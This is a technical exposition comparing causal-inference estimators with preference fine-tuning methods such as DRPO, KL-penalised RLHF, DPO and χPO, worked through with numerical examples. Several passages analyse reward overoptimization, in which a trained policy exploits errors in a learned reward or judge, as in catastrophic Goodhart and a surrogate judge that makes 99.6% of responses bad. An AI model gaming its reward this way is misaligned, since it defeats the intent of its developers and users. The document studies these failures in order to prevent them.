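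DRPO changes the training objective as well as the way it is estimated. It maximises how often the policy's responses win comparisons, rather than their expected reward. Xu and colleagues show that the two objectives have the same optimum if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policies under consideration include the one that maximises expected reward over all policies. Under that model, the response with the highest reward for a prompt also has the highest chance of beating any other response, so always giving it maximises both objectives.

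When the set of policies is limited, the policy with the highest expected reward may not have the highest win rate. Suppose the reference policy always gives a response with reward 0. One policy always gives a response with reward 1, and another gives responses with rewards of 10 and −1 equally often. The second policy has a higher expected reward (4.5 versus 1), but the first beats the reference more often (73% versus 63% of the time).

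A KL penalty also separates the two objectives, even if every policy is available. Let $p(x,a)$ be the chance that response $a$ beats a random response from the reference policy. The solution of the KL-penalised problem given earlier then applies with $p$ in place of $r$:

$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{p(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy almost always gives a response with reward 0, and rarely but equally often gives two others with rewards 5 and 10. These two beat the usual response 99.3% and 99.995% of the time. If a policy were trained to maximise the win rate with $\beta=0.04$, the value in DRPO's experiments, it would choose the better of these two responses only 54% of the time when it gave one of them. If it were trained to maximise expected reward with the same $\beta$, it would choose the better one almost every time. Changing $\beta$ cannot reconcile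 the objectives, because raising the reward from 0 to 5 increases the win rate 74 times as much as raising it from 5 to 10.

An advantage of the change is that a win rate is meaningful even when no reward function can explain people's choices, for example when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it also changes the target, and more comparisons or a better estimate of the reference policy would not reverse that.

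### Clipped ratios and a wrong preference model

The results of Dorn and of Ma and colleagues suggest that clipping should weaken DRPO's protection against a wrong preference model. This is an inference from the formulas, and none of these papers tests it. Suppose that the reference policy is known exactly and that $\hat g(x,a,b)=1-\hat g(x,b,a)$. If $w$ is the true ratio, $\bar w$ the clipped one and $g$ the true preference probability, the bias of the clipped estimator is

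$$\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\bar w(x,a)-w(x,a)\big)\big(g(x,a,b)-\hat g(x,a,b)\big)\Big].$$

Without clipping, the first factor is zero, so an error in the preference model does not bias the estimate. Clipping leaves that error uncorrected for responses whose weights fall outside the permitted range.

In the two-response prompt, training raises the rare response's probability from 1% to 50%. Labellers prefer it to the common response 90% of the time, but the preference model predicts 50% for every pair. The new policy's true win rate against the reference policy is 69.6%. The unclipped correction adds the missing 19.6 points to the model's 50%. Clipping at 2.5 reduces the rare response's weight from 50 to 2.5 and the correction to 0.8 points, so the estimate is 50.8%.

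*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), in an analysis of single tokens, interprets such a cap as replacing the new probability with a clipped version, which equals the original probability times the clipped ratio. In the example, the correction weights the rare response as if the new policy gave it 2.5% of the time instead of 50%. The paper's bound on the resulting bias reaches zero only when the clipping range includes every ratio.

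The amount of data determines whether the cap is worth its bias. With 10,000 comparisons, the unclipped correction in the example has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the bias from clipping is far larger than the noise it removes. With 100 comparisons, the standard error would be 17 points, nearly as large as the correction.

Research on policy evaluation and learning offers ways to adapt the cap. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* drops the weighted residual when the weight exceeds a threshold, and chooses the threshold for each policy by balancing bias against variance. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) shrinks the weights by an amount that can depend on the quality of the reward model. By the same reasoning, a developer with a poor preference model should clip less, if the data allow it.

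The coverage figures of 71% and 34% do not apply to DRPO. They come from trimming, which drops the whole weighted residual, whereas DRPO's clipping keeps part of it. They also describe confidence intervals for a fixed target, while DRPO uses its estimate to choose a policy. At the start of training, the new policy equals the reference policy, so all the ratios are 1 and clipping has no effect.

The problem grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The reference policy beats itself half the time, so training can raise the win rate by at most 0.5. If the estimated win rate stays between 0 and 1, a penalty of $\beta=0.04$ allows a KL divergence of up to $0.5/0.04=12.5$ nats. At that distance the average log ratio of the policy's own responses is 12.5, but the cap corresponds to a log ratio of only 0.92. The correction would then be weakest on the responses that training has promoted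 most, and an inaccurate preference model is most likely to have overstated the quality of those same responses. Repeating the film-review test with a wrong preference model and caps of 2.5, 10, 40 and 100 would show how much the correction still protects against errors in the preference model.

### Correcting the ratio of a whole response

The correction by Ma and colleagues might restore what clipping removes from DRPO. The mathematics of the two settings is closely matched, although no source here makes the comparison. If a pool contains equal numbers of responses from the new and reference policies, and $s$ is the probability that a given response came from the new one, then $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}=s/(1-s)$, which has the same form as the weight in a difference-in-differences study. Trimming where $1-s$ is below 0.05 corresponds to dropping ratios above 19, and the slope at $1-s=0$ would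 estimate the preference model's average error on responses that are far more likely under the new policy.

The correction would work only if the ratio were right for the complete response, so token-level ratios would not be enough. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes cumulative ratios, which also account for the text before each token. Without the right ratio, the correction would depend on the preference model being right, in which case no correction would be needed.

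The preference model's error would also have to change smoothly as $1-s$ approaches zero, and the comparisons would have to include enough responses with $1-s$ near zero to show the trend. This is the hardest condition to meet. Because importance weights average 1 under the reference policy, at most about four in a million of its responses can have a log ratio of 12.5 or more. The expected number in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons is less than one. In the Medicaid study, the correction applied to only a few per cent of the comparison observations, and there were many similar counties just above the threshold. Here it might have to apply to most of the new policy's responses, and be estimated from responses that are nothing like them.

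Finally, the slope would have to be accurate for every policy that training considers. Ma and colleagues prove their result for a target fixed in advance, but each training step changes the ratios, and training would favour policies whose estimated slope happened to be too high. Using ratios for a few features, such as length and tone, might make the correction practical, but the preference model's average error would then have to be the same under both policies for responses that share those features.

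## The KL penalty as a limited change of treatment

The ATE compares treating everyone with treating no one, so estimating it requires data on how treatment affects the kinds of patients doctors almost never treat. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes studying a smaller change, which multiplies everyone's odds of treatment by the same factor. The KL penalty in fine-tuning also limits how far a policy moves from the reference policy, and when there are only two possible responses, the optimal policy follows Kennedy's formula. But in fine-tuning the factor can be very large, and it depends on the estimated reward.

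### Multiplying the odds of treatment

A person with propensity score $e$ has odds of treatment of $e/(1-e)$. Multiplying these odds by a factor $d$ gives a new probability of treatment,

$$q=\frac{d\,e}{d\,e+1-e}.$$

With $d=1.5$, a patient's chance of treatment would rise from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to 1.5%. A chance of exactly 0% or 100% would not change, so the intervention never treats anyone who could not have had the treatment. Kennedy's method therefore needs no overlap assumption, but it still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

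We can estimate the mean outcome under the new probabilities by weighting treated people by $d/(de+1-e)$ and untreated people by $1/(de+1-e)$. If $d$ is above 1, no weight exceeds $d$, however small the propensity score. The table shows this method applied to the penicillin data.

| Factor $d$ | On penicillin, no allergy record | On penicillin, allergy record | Recover overall | Weight of the ten rare patients |
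|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (current practice) | 50% | 5% | 71.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 10% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 80% | 17% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| 14 | 93% | 42% | 74.6% | 8.5 |
| Everyone treated | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 20 |

Recovery peaks near $d=14$, where nearly all patients without a record take penicillin but most of those with one still avoid it. As $d$ grows further, recovery approaches 74%, the rate when everyone is treated. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) therefore describes the ATE as a special case of incremental effects when overlap holds.

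The weights are smaller because the target has changed, so a larger study would not turn the 73.1% at $d=2$ into 74%. But the analyst makes the change explicit by stating $d$, and the result still describes all 1,000 patients. Like the overlap-weighted effect, the target depends on how doctors prescribe now. Kennedy notes that this makes double robustness impossible here, so the propensity model has to be right even if the outcome model is.

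### Incarceration and marriage

Kennedy used the method to study how incarceration affects marriage, with data from an annual US survey of young people. The analysis included 4,781 people with some history of delinquency. The treatment was whether a person was incarcerated in each year from 2001 to 2010, and the outcome was whether they were married in 2010.

The usual approach would compare sending everyone to prison with sending no one, year by year. Overlap probably fails in both directions, because some people had almost no chance of going to prison and others were partway through long sentences. An earlier analysis also used a model with only two parameters for the 1,024 possible ten-year incarceration histories.

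The observed marriage rate was 29.4%. Kennedy estimated that it would fall to 28.1% if the odds of incarceration doubled every year and to 23.6% if they quadrupled, but would rise only to 29.7% if they halved. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of marriage was 0.87 to 1.00 for doubling and 0.59 to 0.91 for quadrupling. A test of whether any factor between 0.2 and 5 had an effect gave a p-value of 0.049, so the evidence for an effect is borderline.

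These estimates describe what might happen if courts became harsher or more lenient in general. They don't show whom a judge should imprison, and Kennedy calls such effects more descriptive than prescriptive. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) makes the method prescriptive by giving each person a separate factor $d(x)$ and choosing the factors that maximise the estimated outcome. In simulated studies of 1,000 people, some with very small propensity scores, two of the paper's three estimators produced the best policies, and three standard methods that assign each person to treatment or no treatment produced the worst.

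*Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) also shows how to learn a policy of this kind, with an optional penalty. Without some restriction, the best factor $d(x)$ is infinite for everyone who benefits from treatment and zero for everyone it harms.

### The same formula in fine-tuning

Recall that the optimal KL-penalised policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\exp(r(x,a)/\beta)$. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reference probability $e$ and B with $1-e$. The optimal probability of A is then

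$$\frac{e\,\exp(r_A/\beta)}{e\,\exp(r_A/\beta)+(1-e)\exp(r_B/\beta)}=\frac{d\,e}{d\,e+1-e},\qquad d=\exp\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}\right).$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp(r_B/\beta)$ gives the right-hand form, which is Kennedy's formula. The formula also holds for two groups of responses, such as refusals and answers, if all responses within each group have the same reward. Then $e$ is the total reference probability of one group.

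The match is an inference from the two formulas, although causal researchers have come close to stating it. In *Incremental effects for continuous exposures* (2024), Schindl, Shen and Kennedy credit Díaz and Hejazi (2020) with pointing out that multiplying the odds is an exponential tilt. A tilt multiplies each probability by the exponential of a score and rescales the results to sum to one. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) shows that, among treatment distributions with a given mean, a tilt has the smallest KL divergence from current practice.

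Kennedy's single factor has a similar justification. Suppose a hospital wants to treat a larger share of its patients while changing its prescribing as little as possible in average KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the hospital should multiply every patient's odds of treatment by the same $d$. A fine-tuned policy has a different $d$ for each prompt, because reward differences vary between prompts. In this respect it is closer to the policies of Zhao and colleagues.

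The table shows what happens to a response with a reference probability of 1% and a reward 1 point higher than the alternative's. The last column gives the effective sample size for estimating the new policy's value from 10,000 responses sampled from the reference policy.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Factor $d$ | New probability | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 9,700 |
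| 0.62 | 5 | 4.8% | 8,700 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 280 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 100 |

The change is modest with $d=5$ but almost total with $\beta=0.1$. A policy that always gives the rare response has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats, from the reference policy. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.46 points, less than half of the 0.99 points of reward the policy gains. Making the response 100 times rarer, with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, would raise the penalty to only 0.92 points.

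Kennedy's limit on the weights is useful when $d$ is 5 but not when it is 22,000. Schindl and colleagues prove a related result for continuous treatments such as doses, where the tilt multiplies the probability of dose $a$ by $\exp(\delta a)$. They show that no method can estimate the mean outcome more accurately than an effective sample size of about $n/\delta$ allows. Tilting removes the formal assumption of overlap, but estimating the effect of a strong tilt still requires data on rare treatments. Removing the assumption also helps little with language models, because their overlap violations are mostly practical.

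The factor can be large even when the reward is bounded. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the predicted probability that a response beats a reference response, which lies between 0 and 1. Reward differences are then at most 1, but with $\beta=0.1$ the factor can reach about 22,000.

### When the estimated reward sets the factor

In Kennedy's method, the analyst fixes $d$ in advance. An error in the outcome model can make the estimate wrong, but it doesn't change who gets the treatment. In fine-tuning, the estimated reward difference determines $d$, so an error in that difference multiplies the odds by $\exp(\text{error}/\beta)$.

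Suppose the reference policy chooses between two equally good responses and gives one of them 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 independently sampled pairs, about 198 contain both responses, and the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about 0.14. With $\beta=0.1$, overestimating the rare response's relative reward by one standard error multiplies its odds by about 4 and raises its probability to 4%. With only 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.45, and an overestimate of that size raises the probability to 47%.

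These errors make the rare response more common even when they average zero across prompts. If the reward model overrates the rare response by 0.5, the response's probability rises from 1% to 60%. If the model underrates it by 0.5, the probability falls to 0.007%. When both errors are equally common, the policy gives the rare response 30% of the time.

A standard identity, which *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) includes, describes this more generally. Let $\lambda=1/\beta$. As $\lambda$ increases, the average of any quantity under the optimal policy changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward. If the learned reward is the true reward $u$ plus an error $\varepsilon$, then

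$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]=\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)+\operatorname{Cov}(u,\varepsilon),\qquad\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}[u]=\operatorname{Var}(u)+\operatorname{Cov}(u,\varepsilon).$$

When the error is unrelated to the true reward, weakening the penalty increases both averages, so the policy gets better but the reward model also overrates it more. True reward starts to fall only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of $u$. This can happen late in training, when most of the responses the policy still gives have high scores and the worse ones do only because of errors. This is one possible cause of the rise and fall in true reward that researchers observe in overoptimization.

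*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence grows at a rate of $\lambda$ times the variance of the learned reward. The same $\beta$ therefore allows a larger change on prompts where the learned reward varies more, even if the extra variation is error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists how estimation error grows during optimisation among the field's most important open problems.

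*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where an automatic judge's errors are rare but harmful. A model almost always gives a good response, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally gives bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good response correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score. The paper's expression for the probability of a bad response after further training has Kennedy's form. If bad responses make up 1% of the original output, the judge scores them at 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then 99.6% of responses are bad after training. Yet the judge's mean squared error on the original model's output is only 0.04, so a check on typical responses might not reveal the problem.

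### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence no longer guarantees a small change in average score when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

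For example, suppose a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy raises this probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

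With heavy tails, the gain stays the same while the KL penalty falls almost to zero. A rare response contributes roughly its new probability times the log of its weight to the KL divergence, and this log grows more slowly than the score. Under a normal distribution, by contrast, a score 1,000 standard deviations above the mean has a log probability of about −500,000, so giving such responses 1% of the time would add about 5,000 nats.

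If the extreme scores are errors, the new policy is hardly better than the old one, because it gives almost the same responses. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit.

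Their failure result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that the learned reward and the KL divergence both grow large during training, in which case true quality might also improve. Real scores cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many possible responses of a given length, but they can behave similarly over the range that matters.

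Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 sequences from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores were approximately normal. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They found no sign that these models could fail in the way the theorem describes, though they did not search every sequence.

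Even when errors have light tails, the penalty can fail if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality follows a standard normal distribution, scores are exact for very good and very bad responses, and scores for middling responses have large normal errors that average zero. Nearly all responses with extremely high scores are then middling ones that the reward model overrates, so average quality is no better than before optimization. They suggest that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimization even though reward models seem to have light tails.

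Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^\alpha],$$

where $w$ is the importance weight. It approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At order 2 it is the log of the mean squared weight, and so closely related to chi-squared penalties. In the example above, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 nats at the lower threshold to 18.4 at the higher one, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average score when the chance of a score above $t$ falls roughly like $\exp(-t^\theta)$. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions, but not ones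 as heavy as $1/t^3$.

One experiment compared KL and Rényi penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one for evaluation. Raising the small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, while keeping their signs, created heavy tails. The evaluation score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

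The experiment does not isolate the effect of heavy tails. Raising scores to a power preserves their order but not the differences between them, which determine $d$. Scores of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256 under the 8th power, so with $\beta=1$ the optimal KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{255}$ instead of $e$. Rényi divergence also increases with its order, so at a fixed $\beta$ a higher order changes both the form of the penalty and its strength. KL runs with a larger $\beta$ would show how much of the benefit comes from a stronger penalty alone.

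### The reference policy as part of the target

Even with a perfect reward model and unlimited data, a fixed KL penalty makes the optimal policy depend on the reference policy. Suppose one of two responses has a reward 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, so $d$ is about 7.4. The optimal policy gives the better response 7% of the time if the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, and 88% of the time if the reference policy gives it half the time. Two developers with the same labellers but different reference policies can therefore aim for quite different policies, however many comparisons they collect.

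The KL penalty changes the target if the goal is to maximise expected reward, but not if the developers want the trained model to stay similar to the reference policy for its own sake. Dandapanthula and colleagues use the second standard when they judge a model by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

One argument for including the reference policy comes from a Bayesian interpretation that Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which the reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood and the optimal policy is the posterior. The reference policy contains knowledge and a range of styles that a reward learned from comparisons may not capture. With no penalty, the optimal policy would always give the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. With $\beta=1$ and two responses that start out equally likely, the optimal policy instead gives each response as often as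 labellers prefer it, for example 73% and 27% of the time.

An ordinary prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but the reference policy keeps its influence however many comparisons the developers collect, because the exponent is always $r/\beta$. This permanent influence makes sense if the reference policy has qualities that the final model should keep, but less so if it is only a first guess at what labellers want.

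Kwa and colleagues take the opposite view, that the penalty's main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) goes further and examines whether developers could drop the penalty if the reward model were deliberately pessimistic. On this view, a fixed $\beta$ resembles a fixed cap on importance weights. The bias it introduces is worth accepting while the reward model is poor, but developers should reduce $\beta$ as the reward model improves. Moving the reference policy during training also fits this view better, since it gradually gives up the original prior.

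The KL penalty is a poorly targeted safeguard because its size depends on the reference probabilities, not on how uncertain the reward is. In the 88% case, both responses are common, and thousands of comparisons might establish beyond doubt which is better. The penalty would still make the policy give the worse one 12% of the time. When the reference policy generated the data, rare responses usually have few comparisons, so the penalty roughly matches the uncertainty. It may not match at all if another model generated the data. DPO may also fail to enforce the penalty on responses missing from its data.

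Most of the experiments on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm compare win rates without subtracting anything for KL divergence from the reference policy. By that standard, the KL penalty is worthwhile only if it leads to better responses.

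## Stronger penalties for poorly covered responses

Unlike a KL penalty, a pessimistic penalty depends on how uncertain a response's reward is. A pessimistic learner scores each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data, instead of by the best estimate, and picks the policy with the highest score. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, prove that such a learner needs good overlap only for the best policy, if the analyst knows the propensities. Huang, Zhan and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for preference fine-tuning by adding the chi-squared divergence to DPO's penalty.

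### Choosing treatments by a lower bound

The usual "greedy" approach estimates the value of every policy and picks the highest. Policies that rely on rare treatments have the noisiest estimates, so one of them can come out on top by luck. Jin and colleagues instead maximise

$$\hat Q(\pi)-U(\pi),\qquad U(\pi)=c\,V(\pi),$$

where $\hat Q(\pi)$ is a doubly robust estimate of the policy's value, $V(\pi)$ measures how much that estimate could vary by chance, and $c$ is a multiplier. They define $V$ as the largest of three quantities. In the penicillin data it equals

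$$V(\pi)=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{1}{e(X_i,\pi(X_i))}},$$

where $e(x,a)$ is the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives treatment $a$. The formula uses no outcomes, so a lucky result cannot reduce the penalty.

Suppose that, by luck, 7 rather than 5 of the 10 patients with an allergy record recovered on penicillin. The table uses plain weighting and $c=1$.

| Policy | True recovery | Estimate | $V$ | Estimate minus $V$ |
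|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin for everyone | 74% | 78% | 7.5 points | 70.5% |
| Penicillin except for patients with a record | 76% | 76% | 4.3 points | 71.7% |

The greedy learner gives everyone penicillin, while the pessimistic learner makes the right choice. If these patients' true recovery rate on penicillin is 50% and the other results stay the same, the greedy learner makes this mistake 17% of the time. The pessimistic learner makes it only when at least 8 of the 10 recover, which happens 5% of the time.

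The general guarantee has a short proof. Suppose $U$ is large enough that every policy's estimate lies within $U(\pi)$ of its true value $Q(\pi)$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy the learner picks and $\pi^*$ the best one. Then

$$Q(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat Q(\hat\pi)-U(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat Q(\pi^*)-U(\pi^*)\;\ge\;Q(\pi^*)-2U(\pi^*).$$

The middle step holds because the learner picked the policy with the highest score, and the outer steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates. The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best policy, however uncertain the other estimates are. A greedy learner's guarantee depends instead on the least accurate estimate of any policy.

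If the best policy only uses treatments with propensities of at least $C_*$, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/(C_*n)}$, where $d$ measures how many different policies the learner can choose from. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the pessimistic learner still does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

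The multiplier in the theorem is very conservative. For the four ways of treating the two kinds of patient, with 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, it is about 67, which makes the penalties larger than any possible recovery rate. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points would require nearly six million patients. Jin and colleagues therefore choose the multiplier by cross-validation in practice.

They compared the two learners in simulations with ten treatments. When the data covered the best treatments well but not the others, the pessimistic learner usually chose better policies. When good coverage alternated between better and worse treatments, a small penalty helped but a large one hurt. When the best treatments were very rare in the data, both learners did badly. They also converted 33 classification datasets into treatment problems, with an adaptive algorithm choosing the treatments.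 The pessimistic learner did better than the other learner on many of these datasets, and about as well where overlap was good throughout.

All of this requires known propensities. Jin and colleagues leave estimated propensities for future work, because their error is hard to judge when the treatment is very rare. This limitation is serious for hospital records but less so for language models.

### A penalty that matches the error

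Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimization is unavoidable when the comparisons leave out some responses, or whether existing algorithms waste information in the comparisons. They say a method has only an all-policy guarantee if the amount of data it needs depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy it might choose. It has a single-policy guarantee if that amount depends only on the coefficient of the policy it is trying to match.

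Earlier pessimistic algorithms achieved single-policy guarantees by listing all the reward functions consistent with the data and optimising against the worst of them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes this approach as impossible to implement for language models. Huang and colleagues replace it with a penalty.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean squared error of the learned reward differences on the reference policy's responses, and let $C_\pi$ be the coverage coefficient, or mean squared weight, of a policy $\pi$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the learned reward can overstate the policy's value by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. If the learner subtracts a penalty of $\beta C_\pi$, the remaining overstatement is at most

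$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}-\beta C_\pi\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy, so moving further from the reference policy cannot increase the overstatement beyond this limit. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because $C_\pi$ can be very large while the KL divergence stays small.

### Changing one line of DPO

To apply this penalty without training a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues modify DPO. Their method is chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. If $z$ is the ratio $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$, DPO's implied reward is $\beta\log z$, up to a constant for each prompt. χPO replaces the logarithm with

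$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

and minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(z_+)-\beta\phi(z_-)\big),$$

where $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. If the largest possible reward is $R$ and the smallest is 0, the algorithm also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to between $-2R$ and $2R$.

This function $\phi$, called the link function, comes from a penalty that adds the KL divergence to half the usual chi-squared divergence. The derivative of $\frac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ is $z+\log z$. A pure chi-squared penalty does not work in a DPO-style loss because the optimal policy under it can give some responses zero probability, and the reward then cannot be recovered from the policy. The KL term prevents this, and the guarantee holds even if that term has a much smaller weight.

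The main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. If $J$ is the expected true reward, then with high probability, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}+\beta C_{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The term $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$ reflects how accurately the data can evaluate $\pi^*$. The term $\beta C_{\pi^*}$ is bias, because the penalty counts against $\pi^*$ even if $\pi^*$ is better. The last term is the remaining overoptimization, which grows as the penalty weakens.

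Here $\varepsilon^2$ is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$ makes all three terms equal. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a coverage coefficient $C_{\pi^*}$ of 2, the best $\beta$ is about 0.07 and each term is about 0.14. With a coefficient of 25, the best $\beta$ is 0.02 and each term is 0.5.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the $\varepsilon$ in the bound includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R=5$. Huang and colleagues regard this factor as inherent in the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is far better than another, labellers almost always choose it, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is.

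### The largest ratio each penalty allows

Under either penalty, the best policy must give at least one response a ratio of 1 or less, because the probabilities add up to 1. No other response's reward exceeds that one's by more than $R$. With DPO's penalty, every ratio $z$ therefore satisfies $\log z\le R/\beta$, so it is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. With χPO's penalty, $z+\log z\le1+R/\beta$. When $z$ is above 1, $\log z$ is positive, so $z$ is at most $1+R/\beta$.

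| $\beta$ (with $R=1$) | Largest ratio, KL penalty | Largest ratio, χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 21 |
| 0.005 | $7\times10^{86}$ | 201 |

In the earlier example, one response has a reference probability of 1% and a reward 1 point higher than the alternative's. With $\beta=0.1$, χPO's optimal policy produces that response only 8.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% under the KL penalty. This caution helps if the 1-point advantage is an error, but it loses reward if the advantage is real.

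### Four responses and a wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible responses. When their parameter $n$ is 10, the reference policy gives a usual response 50% of the time, a poor one 40% of the time, and two rare ones 5% of the time each. The usual response has a true reward of 0.5, and the poor one has a reward of 0. One rare response is good, with a reward of 1, and the other is bad, with a reward of 0.

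The learner chooses between two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. About 12% of the time, none of the ten comparisons includes either rare response. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows what happens if it does.

| $\beta$ | Bad response, DPO | Bad response, χPO | Average true reward, DPO | Average true reward, χPO |
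|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 45% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 97% | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The reference policy averages 0.30, and a policy that always gave the usual response would get 0.50. No method could be expected to find the good rare response from these comparisons, but a conservative one should at least favour the usual response. χPO does this over a wider range of $\beta$ than DPO. It still fails at $\beta=0.02$, where the largest ratio is 51, because a response that starts at 5% needs a ratio of only 20 to reach 100%.

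The example also shows another reason DPO can lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO lowers the probability of the usual response from 50% to 6% and that of the common poor one from 40% to 0.03%, although these are the only two responses in the data. χPO raises the probability of the usual response to 72%.

With ten comparisons and the best $\beta$ for each method, the average reward is about 0.34 for DPO and 0.37 for χPO. This small difference grows in relative terms as $n$ increases, which also makes the rare responses rarer. At $n=10{,}000$, the best DPO policy earns 0.01 less than always giving the usual response, and the best χPO policy earns 0.0003 less. But with $\beta=1/\ln n$, DPO's shortfall on this prompt still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so this prompt alone does not show that DPO fails for every choice of $\beta$.

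Huang and colleagues prove the stronger claim by adding a second, equally common prompt, on which the usual response is better than the others by a small margin (0.038 at $n=10{,}000$). DPO needs a strong penalty to avoid following the wrong reward on the original prompt, but that penalty keeps it from acting on the small, correct difference on the new one. DPO's shortfall cannot shrink faster than $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$, whereas χPO's shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. At $n=10{,}000$, the smallest possible shortfalls are about 0.013 for DPO and 0.0013 for χPO.

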